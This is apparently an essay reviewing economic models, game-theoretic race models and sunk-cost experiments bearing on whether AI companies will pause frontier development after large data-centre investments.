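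The pause is valuable only for the information it provides. If it provided none, it would only reduce the value of finishing from 20 to 5. A test that caught a harmful model half the time, and never raised a false alarm, would make the pause worth about 48, which is still more than the 20 from finishing without a test.

Spending the money also makes the test more valuable. Before building, at a 3% chance of harm, even a perfect test would have been worth only 9.7 because the project's profit was small, so it would not have been worth buying for 15. After building, the same test is worth 86.7. In this example, the investment strengthens the case for a pause, even though it weakens the case for abandoning the project.

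The elevenfold increase in tolerated risk depends on the data centre being useless for anything else. If the company could sell it for 60, finishing would gain only 50 more than stopping, and the company would tolerate a 1.67% risk. AI companies can usually put their chips to other uses, so money already spent should affect their decisions less than in the example. The example also assumes that the chance of harm is known, but for the worst outcomes it is not.

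### Counting both kinds of error

The same figures help to explain an attempt to reconcile precaution with the "innovation principle", which the European Commission uses to check that its proposals don't needlessly hinder innovation. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. A regulator can err by blocking a technology that would have been safe or by allowing one that turns out to be harmful. Kaivanto thinks both principles, in their weak forms, require the regulator to count all the losses from each mistake.

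In the worked example, wrongly blocking the project costs 10 before the company builds the data centre and 110 afterwards. Wrongly allowing it costs about 2,900 in either case. A regulator who weighs the costs of both errors will therefore become more permissive after the investment, even if the evidence of danger stays the same. Kaivanto also uses the framework to justify regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a new technology under supervision, and to explain their limits.

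Kaivanto's approach removes the contradiction between the principles, but a regulator still has to estimate how likely each error is. The timing of the regulator's decision also matters, because a company that expects more leniency after it has invested has a reason to invest early.

### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI when nobody yet knows whether it will lead to disaster. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, so they keep suffering damage. The damage increases with how capable the technology has become.

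People become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% probability of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, this probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first and the others should follow as confidence grows.

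Adoption should be very slow on these assumptions. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it raises growth to 3.8%, almost 60. The better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. The result reverses when the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

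Like the firm in the worked example, firms in the model bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too quickly. A tax on each sector could correct this if it equalled the expected damage that firms ignore. A simpler rule would bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it had a long enough safety record.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true probabilities or damages. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If people learn how to prevent accidents through early use, some use should happen sooner. The model covers the use of AI across the economy and doesn't include the cost of building data centres, so it can't show what a company should do after it has paid for one.

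In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people who learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. Waiting may reveal a side effect that no amount of immediate testing could show. Scaling up can also reveal dangers, but the model assumes that it is irreversible, so holding back is valuable if bad news may arrive later.

The recommended policy caps how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in. The cap is set at the level the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself. This works even if the company knows more than the regulator, because the company is always at least as keen to expand as society is. If even the company chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something that would also make the regulator hold back.

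After a large investment, a regulator may lose the will to enforce a strict policy it announced before the technology grew. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with the best guaranteed outcome, their speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit perfectly, and that there is only one company, with no construction costs or debts to repay.

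### Growth against the risk of extinction

The harm of 3,000 in the worked example is a sum of money. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) instead considers human extinction, asking how large a risk of it people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones made up these figures to illustrate the trade-off.

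How long people should use the AI depends heavily on their risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, they should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold increase in consumption. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years and accept a total risk of only 4%. At higher risk aversion, extra consumption quickly becomes less valuable to people who are already well off, while staying alive to enjoy it becomes more valuable. If the annual risk is 2%, people should not use the AI at all, even with a coefficient of 1.

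In the second model, people face the whole risk when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction they should accept. Normal growth is 2% a year, and "infinite consumption" is a limiting case in which AI immediately gives everyone as much as they could want.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates fall by half | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
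| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For people with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. The prospect of a longer life justifies a much larger risk, because people are then risking their lives to gain more life. The economic case for accepting the danger therefore rests much more on the medical benefits that Amodei expects than on making people richer.

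Past investment would barely change the cut-offs, because hundreds of billions of dollars are small next to the value of decades of faster growth for everyone. It can still dominate a company's own decision, because the company compares it with its revenue.

Jones leaves out spending on safety and the possibility of waiting until the risk falls. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

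In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers delaying AI far more capable than humans, but counts only the interests of people already alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average. If the AI could keep their death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more. On these assumptions, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

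These limits apply to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Even when the acceptable risk is very high, a delay that makes the launch safer can be worthwhile. On Bostrom's basic figures, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year they wait. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile when safety research lowers that chance by about two percentage points. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research goes very quickly, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

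In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who supports stopping, calls this position accelerationism and describes it as "abhorrent". The argument's biggest limitation is that it leaves out future generations, whose lives extinction would also prevent. Bostrom cautions that a full judgement would have to include factors he sets aside. But counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk falls if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90% if AI also halves death rates, because every later generation would live longer.

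### The length and cost of a pause

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to cover pauses. A coding error affected the published results on the best length of a pause. A correction in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all, so numerical answers can be fragile.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a pause in more detail. The company in Gan's model divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI systems more capable and making them safer. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months. Whether it can do both depends on how much protection each month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

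Gan takes most of the main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures cover the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. To stay under the ceiling, the company would have to make its final model about 57 times safer, which means halving the danger almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, so the promises are compatible. They would conflict if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

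Gan proposes that the company learn first and then develop. For a year, it uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can make the same progress using an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. The company can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8%.

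By these figures, a six-week delay like Anthropic's might reduce later danger by roughly 28% if the company used all its computing power for safety research during those weeks, or by roughly 11% if it used only the 5% that Gan treats as normal. Both estimates depend on the forecasting group's judgements, and many AI researchers think the risk of catastrophe is far below 75%.

Under the year-long plan, customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from the company's services over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss starts with a pause of seven and a half months, and customers lose only 4.1%. Those losses look small next to the reduction in risk, but they come at the beginning, and under the year-long plan customers get nothing for 30 months.

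Gan assumes that the company's computing power keeps growing throughout. Somebody would have to keep paying for new chips while the company had almost nothing to sell, so even a worthwhile pause could bankrupt it. Gan also fixes the lead over rivals at 12 months and assumes that the company obeys the rules.

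## Game models of developers in competition

In Gan's model, no rival could overtake the company while it waited. Real developers rarely have that protection, so whether one company's pause makes anyone safer depends largely on how its rivals respond.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

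| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows down, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and nothing by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 5 each, when they could have had 8 each by slowing down. A promise from B to slow down doesn't change this, because A still gains by racing if B keeps it.

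*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that people who favour racing often describe AI development this way, but disputes the description. Buntz (2026), in *The gunslinger's dilemma*, draws a similar table for spending on data centres. A company that holds back while its rivals build may lose capacity, staff and customers. Executives who overspend can at least say that they followed the rest of the industry.

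The payoffs above leave out the danger. Suppose that if either company races, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Each company's expected payoff then falls by 40% whenever at least one of them races.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. A should still race if B races, but should now slow down if B slows down, so both racing and both slowing down are stable outcomes. With these payoffs, A does better by slowing down if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do the same. Assurance that the other company will slow down is therefore enough, and nobody has to punish a company for racing.

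*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma", because the dangers are so extreme. Some executives talk as if they agree. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause as long as all his competitors were certain to join it. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have a reason to say this, since it gains when its rivals slow down.

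In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 20%, because racing against a rival that has slowed down is then worth less than 8, the payoff from slowing down too. A company that puts the risk at 5% will race even if it has verified that its rival has slowed down, because verification doesn't settle how large the risk is.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Four correspond to payoffs in the tables: a large benefit when everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from cheating, and a bad result for everyone if nobody cooperates. The fifth is trust, which is A's estimate of how likely B is to slow down.

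### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

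A team's payoff is 1 if it builds the AI successfully, and every team's payoff is 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 minus its enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Each extra win is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level equals μ / (enmity × *n*). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

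The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and greater enmity both increase the danger. Knowledge of capabilities increases it too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut safety. A team that knows it has a large lead can be careful, but on average the added danger in close races outweighs this. Danger falls when skill counts for more than risk-taking. If μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 0%, 33% or 42% chance of disaster, depending on what they know about capabilities.

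In the same set-up, two teams that know nothing, with an enmity of 1, each choose a safety level of 0.5. If one switches to complete safety and the other doesn't react, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 44%. A safety level of 0.83 would lower that chance slightly further, to about 43%, because the careful team would win more often. Beyond that point, extra caution mainly makes the less careful rival more likely to win.

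In this model, teams choose once and can't react to each other. Later models relax its assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mention one by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which teams can learn more by waiting, and one by Emery-Xu and colleagues on how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

### One company's restraint and a common rule

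*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to the earlier model of a pause. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Each company keeps all the benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the danger its speed adds, so it will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces danger 33 times as much as a rule binding all three would require.

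Companies that race take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier model. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If a common rule can delay them by at most 12 months, the chance falls only to 47%.

If one company adopted the slow pace and the other two carried on as before, Gan's formula would put the industry's risk at about 61%. Gan finds that the rivals would in fact partly slow down, but one company's restraint would still achieve much less than a common rule. It would achieve more than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where only the winner's safety matters, because in Gan's model each company adds to the danger.

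Requiring more safety work does not remove the pressure to race. In Gan's model, when every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not also raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%.

Gan set the strength of competition to make companies race at an assumed speed, so the results can't show how strong competition really is. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan does it first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds.

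### When companies can watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. There is danger only when the more capable company is ahead of that knowledge. The result depends on how large the danger is:

- When it is low, a company does better by racing than by keeping pace with safety knowledge, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
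- When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- When it is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so constant racing is no longer stable.

In one example with moderate danger, racing is worth only 1.5% more to the leader than slowing down alone, so a fairly small change could reverse the leader's decision. Faster safety progress and more patient companies both make pacing easier to sustain. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, and they would pace more readily if they also counted harm to the public.

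*Racing to Ruin* considers companies that can stop only once and aren't sure whether their rival would ever stop. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster, and with high trust they almost always stop. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped usually helps, but at moderate trust it can backfire, because each company may wait for the other to stop first.

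Researchers have also had people and language models play simplified races. These resemble a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development costs more and moves more slowly. In the version in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The leader wins a prize, but each unsafe move raises a company's chance of losing everything.

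In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe moves, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. This suggests that a company that pauses and loses its lead might cut corners to catch up. But in the game described above, the risk falls only on the company that takes it, so the results can't show how people would behave if one company's risk-taking endangered everyone.

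### How investment changes the game

Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, and in Gan's model companies get more computing power every month whatever they do. Both models therefore apply best to companies that have already paid for their data centres.

The stag hunt table shows the effect of that payment. Suppose a company needs a new data centre, costing 4, to race, but can slow down using the ones it has. Before it builds, racing is worth 2 if the rival slows down and minus 1 if the rival races. Slowing down is worth 8 and 0 in the same cases, so it is better whatever the rival does. Once the company has spent the 4, racing is worth 6 and 3, as in the table, and the company will slow down only if it trusts its rival. The same spending does more damage in the prisoner's dilemma table, where it turns what would have been a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

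A promise to stop also becomes less believable after construction. Racing would have been expensive for the company before, but a rival knows that it could now start training at little extra cost. If that lowers the rival's confidence in the promise below 60%, the rival will race as well. Rent on chips makes this worse, because a company that needs new revenue to pay it may be unable to keep its promise even if it wants to.

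A leader also has more to lose by waiting after it has invested. Its rivals may catch up, and its chips age in the meantime. Buntz expects a top cluster of AI chips bought in early 2026 to be ordinary by 2027 and possibly obsolete by 2029.

Investment can also give a company a reason for caution, because a catastrophe would destroy what it has built. In Gan's model, the race weakens if companies' existing businesses become more valuable while the prize for winning stays the same.

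### Measured gaps between developers

By Gan's figures, three evenly matched companies each have a 33% chance of winning the prize. If one of them delayed by six weeks, its chance would fall only slightly, to about 31%, but a year's delay would lower it to 17%.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead. Its rivals have not obviously slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents.

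Independent estimates broadly support Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones. The research group Epoch finds an average gap of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch counts from public release, and the article suggests adding two months because American companies often hold back their best models for longer.

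That gap would not necessarily close if American companies slowed down. They have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this gives them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the American lead, while limits on computing power or research methods would reduce it. Anthropic delayed training, which is closer to the limits that would reduce the lead.

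A lead measured in months also represents more capability when progress is faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would fall as far behind as it previously would have in twelve.

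### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful company can change how its rivals behave, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt. He also asks new recruits who turned down other companies to tell them which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The approach works best when Anthropic leads, but he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

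Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing both to lead in AI and to raise safety standards, and that it draws its rivals into both races. He argues that it could encourage better practices from second place, and that the safety standards it calls the top are still far too low. His objection is strongest if Anthropic's lead makes rivals hurry more than its example makes them careful, but nobody has measured either effect.

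There is some evidence that developers imitate each other's safety commitments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence about the measures' long-term effectiveness.

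Rivals find a delay harder to copy because they give up more by waiting. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's caution may have shaped its own culture, as Amodei believes, but its main effect on the market was that OpenAI went first.

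### What verification would have to show

In a stag hunt, companies need good evidence that their rivals have slowed down before they slow down themselves. That evidence isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company gains by racing against a rival that has slowed down. With the payoffs above, a fine of more than 2 for racing would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A fine of more than 5 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did.

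Companies that meet repeatedly can also punish each other by racing. Suppose they receive the prisoner's dilemma payoffs every quarter, with a 20% chance each quarter that the game ends. A company that cheats gets 10 a quarter instead of 8 until its rival notices, and 5 from then on. Cheating lowers its expected total payoff if the rival notices within four quarters, but raises it if the company can hide the cheating for five.

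Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for models that companies keep secret until release. At moderate danger, pacing can last only if the period of secrecy is short enough, since a long one lets a company build a large lead before its rival can respond. Inspectors would therefore need to observe training and internal use early, and to check whether a company was using an unreleased model to build its successor.

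Developers would also need an agreed measure of capability. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It has begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible common yardstick. Rivals would still have to trust the figures or let someone check them.

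The small number of companies makes this easier. In the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counted only five that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model costs. But those companies have trade secrets to protect, and Mowshowitz reports that embedded evaluators have not received the full access they were promised. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself is likely to increase secrecy.

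Inspectors would also have to keep watching for as long as the agreement lasted, because a company whose data centre is idle today could resume training tomorrow. But being able to resume quickly helps the agreement in one way: it makes the company's threat to race if a rival cheats easy to believe.

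## Experiments on people who have already invested

In the economic and game models, managers ignore money they can't recover and compare only future gains and losses. Psychologists have tested whether real people do this. They usually give one group a past investment, give another group a smaller one or none, and ask both to make the same choice. If the first group is more willing to carry on, psychologists call the difference the sunk cost effect.

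### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

The best-known experiments are in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). In the only one that used real money, the first 60 people to buy a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. The experimenters left out six people who had come as couples, leaving groups of 18, 19 and 17. Everyone held the same tickets, so the price should not have affected how often they went. Over the first five plays, people who had paid in full used 4.11 tickets on average, while the discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29.

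That evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The two early differences were significant at the 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone, and not on the more usual two-tailed test. A $7 discount also had almost the same effect as a $2 discount, although it reduced the sunk cost much more.

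The other experiments were questionnaires for students. In one, students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when another firm began selling a faster and cheaper one. Some read that the $10 million project was 90% complete, while others read that an employee had just proposed it. Arkes and Blumer also told some students about a company called Acme instead of asking them to imagine running the company themselves.

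| Version of the question | Share who would spend the money |
|---|---|
| Your project is 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Your employee proposes a new $1 million project | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Your employee proposes a new $10 million project | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme's project is 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme's employee proposes a new $1 million project | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The gap is very large, but sunk cost may not explain all of it. Finishing the old project costs $1 million and produces a plane with $10 million of research behind it. The two new projects cost $1 million and $10 million, and each produces a plane with only that amount of research behind it. Someone who ignored past spending could still think the old project was the better bargain, although all three look like poor investments because the rival's plane is superior.

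A question about ski trips avoids this problem. Students imagined buying a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then discovering that both were on the same weekend. In this scenario, they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and could not return or sell either ticket, yet 33 of 61 chose Michigan. Neither trip required further spending, so the higher price was the only obvious reason to prefer Michigan.

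Arkes and Blumer think people persist because stopping would make the earlier spending look wasteful. They also draw on prospect theory, which holds that each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so someone who is already losing will risk a little more for a chance to break even.

Some people have tried to benefit from this reluctance to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents could challenge their licences, because by the time they did, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". An AI company could use a half-built data centre in the same way, even if its own managers were rational, because regulators and the public might not want to waste it.

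### Responsibility for the first decision

Students were more willing to finish the plane when they imagined running the company themselves. Barry Staw had already studied personal responsibility in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), a role-play with 240 business students. The students read about a company with falling income that could put an extra $10 million into developing either its consumer or its industrial products. Some students chose which products got the money, while others read that somebody else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen products had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the consumer and industrial products.

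In Staw's experiment, students gave far more to failing products when they had made the first funding decision themselves, an average of about 65% of the new money. The result became the standard demonstration of escalation of commitment.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. In the mid-1980s, Singer and Singer ran the part of the experiment in which people see their own choice fail, and their 96 participants gave the failing project only 46% of the money. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than Staw tested. Participants gave more to products that had done well, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's study,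 lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022.

Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first decision to write a short justification of it. If people escalate because they want to defend an earlier choice, leaving out that step may have removed much of the cause. This matters for AI because executives who plan a data centre have to justify it to their board and investors, often in public. But the explanation is untested, and people who only read about a business decision may not feel responsible for it anyway.

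### How large the effect is

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 samples from research published between 1976 and 2013. They measured the sunk-cost effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The overall effect was moderate, at 0.50. It was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project, a difference that was not statistically significant.

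The figure of 0.44 is more relevant to an AI company. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with the larger past investment would be keener to continue than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62% of the time. With no effect, this would happen 50% of the time, so past spending influences many decisions but does not determine them.

Unpublished failures could make the average too high, but it would take about 148 missing samples with no effect to bring it down to 0.2. The results also vary widely, which is a larger concern. In a field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. In a computer game about digging for treasure on islands, most players ignored what they had spent on sailing there. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found in 2020 that the same people showed the usual effect in hypothetical questions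 and the opposite effect when making actual choices in a task.

Roth and colleagues averaged only studies that varied how much money had been spent. Staw varied who had made the first decision, so the difficulty in repeating his result does not undermine their average. The evidence that past spending affects people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they persist to defend their own choices.

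The sunk cost effect weakens over time when people decide whether to use something they have already paid for, such as a ticket, but grows when they decide whether to continue a project. Roth and colleagues suggest that people may count the time itself as an investment. This is a reason to expect a stronger effect in an AI programme that has run for years than in a new one.

Training in economics protects people from the sunk cost effect less than might be expected. Arkes and Blumer put the ski question to economics students who had already learned about sunk costs that term, and 33% chose the more expensive trip, compared with 32% of psychology students who had taken economics and 36% of those who had not. A meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from familiarity with economic decisions. But in one study, accountants and MBA students made better decisions than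 psychology students about whether to continue a property project, and in another, people who knew the field well showed no sunk cost effect. The meta-analysis included only three samples of non-students familiar with economic decisions, so it provides little evidence about experienced executives.

### Professionals and good reasons to persist

Isin Guler's 2007 research on venture capital found that firms tend to keep funding weak start-ups. The firms' partners are experienced and can lose a lot of money, so the result can't be dismissed as careless answers to a questionnaire. But the earlier investments weren't assigned at random, so a firm that has funded a start-up for years may know something good about it that outsiders don't.

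Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in 2010 that persistence can be rational for several reasons. Past spending can be informative, since a company that has spent most of a project's budget is often close to finishing. A reputation for completing projects can also be valuable, because suppliers and partners are more willing to commit money to a company that rarely gives up. And a company that has used up most of its funds may be unable to afford an alternative, even one that would have been better at the start.

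All three reasons could apply to an AI developer. A nearly complete data centre needs little more money to finish, investors may hesitate to fund a company that abandons its plans, and money spent on chips cannot fund a different kind of research. As in the economic models, these reasons raise the risk the company will accept without making the next model safer. The reputation argument can also favour precaution if customers and investors value a company that keeps its safety promises.

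In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov similarly separate rational from irrational explanations for why companies persist with computer projects that run late and over budget. The explanation affects which remedy will work. For example, a new chief executive has no need to defend a predecessor's decision to build a data centre, but the company is still bound by its chip contracts and the cost of finishing is still low.

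### What reduces the effect

In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested remedies inside a working organisation because most earlier evidence came from students. They found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the later ones. Reducing the risk that a project would fail did not have the expected benefit.

Even newcomers may be subject to the sunk-cost effect. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) reports eight experiments with 6,076 people, which found that other people's past investments also affect what people choose. For example, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if somebody else had put time, effort and money into it. A new executive or a regulator might therefore be reluctant to waste a data centre that someone else had paid for. An outside decision-maker is still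 useful for other reasons, such as not depending on the company's profits.

Experimenters who compared several remedies found three that worked best:

- People set a minimum target in advance and agreed to change course if the project missed it.
- Their superiors judged them on how they made the decision, not on how it turned out.
- A bad result was less threatening to them.

Reminding people what else they could do with the money also reduces escalation, and setting a budget can too. But a budget can make people stop too early, because they treat the limit as final when spending a little more would be worthwhile.

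A developer could adapt the idea of a minimum target by deciding, before it orders the chips and while it has little to lose, which test results would make it delay training. This works only if the company sticks to that decision. Judging executives on their decisions rather than on the outcomes would help with a different problem. A chief executive who delays a model that later proves harmless will look foolish, even if the delay was a good decision.

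### How far the results apply to AI companies

Most of the experiments involve financially failing projects. Leading AI companies have fast-growing revenue, so their managers may see further investment as a way to increase gains, not to recover losses. If so, prospect theory's explanation, that people take risks to break even, fits them poorly. The wish to avoid waste fits better, because managers of a growing company can still dislike leaving an expensive data centre idle.

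Participants usually had to either finish a project or abandon it and accept that the money was gone. Pausing AI development doesn't require accepting that loss, so it should provoke less resistance. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a large investment does not always prevent a pause.

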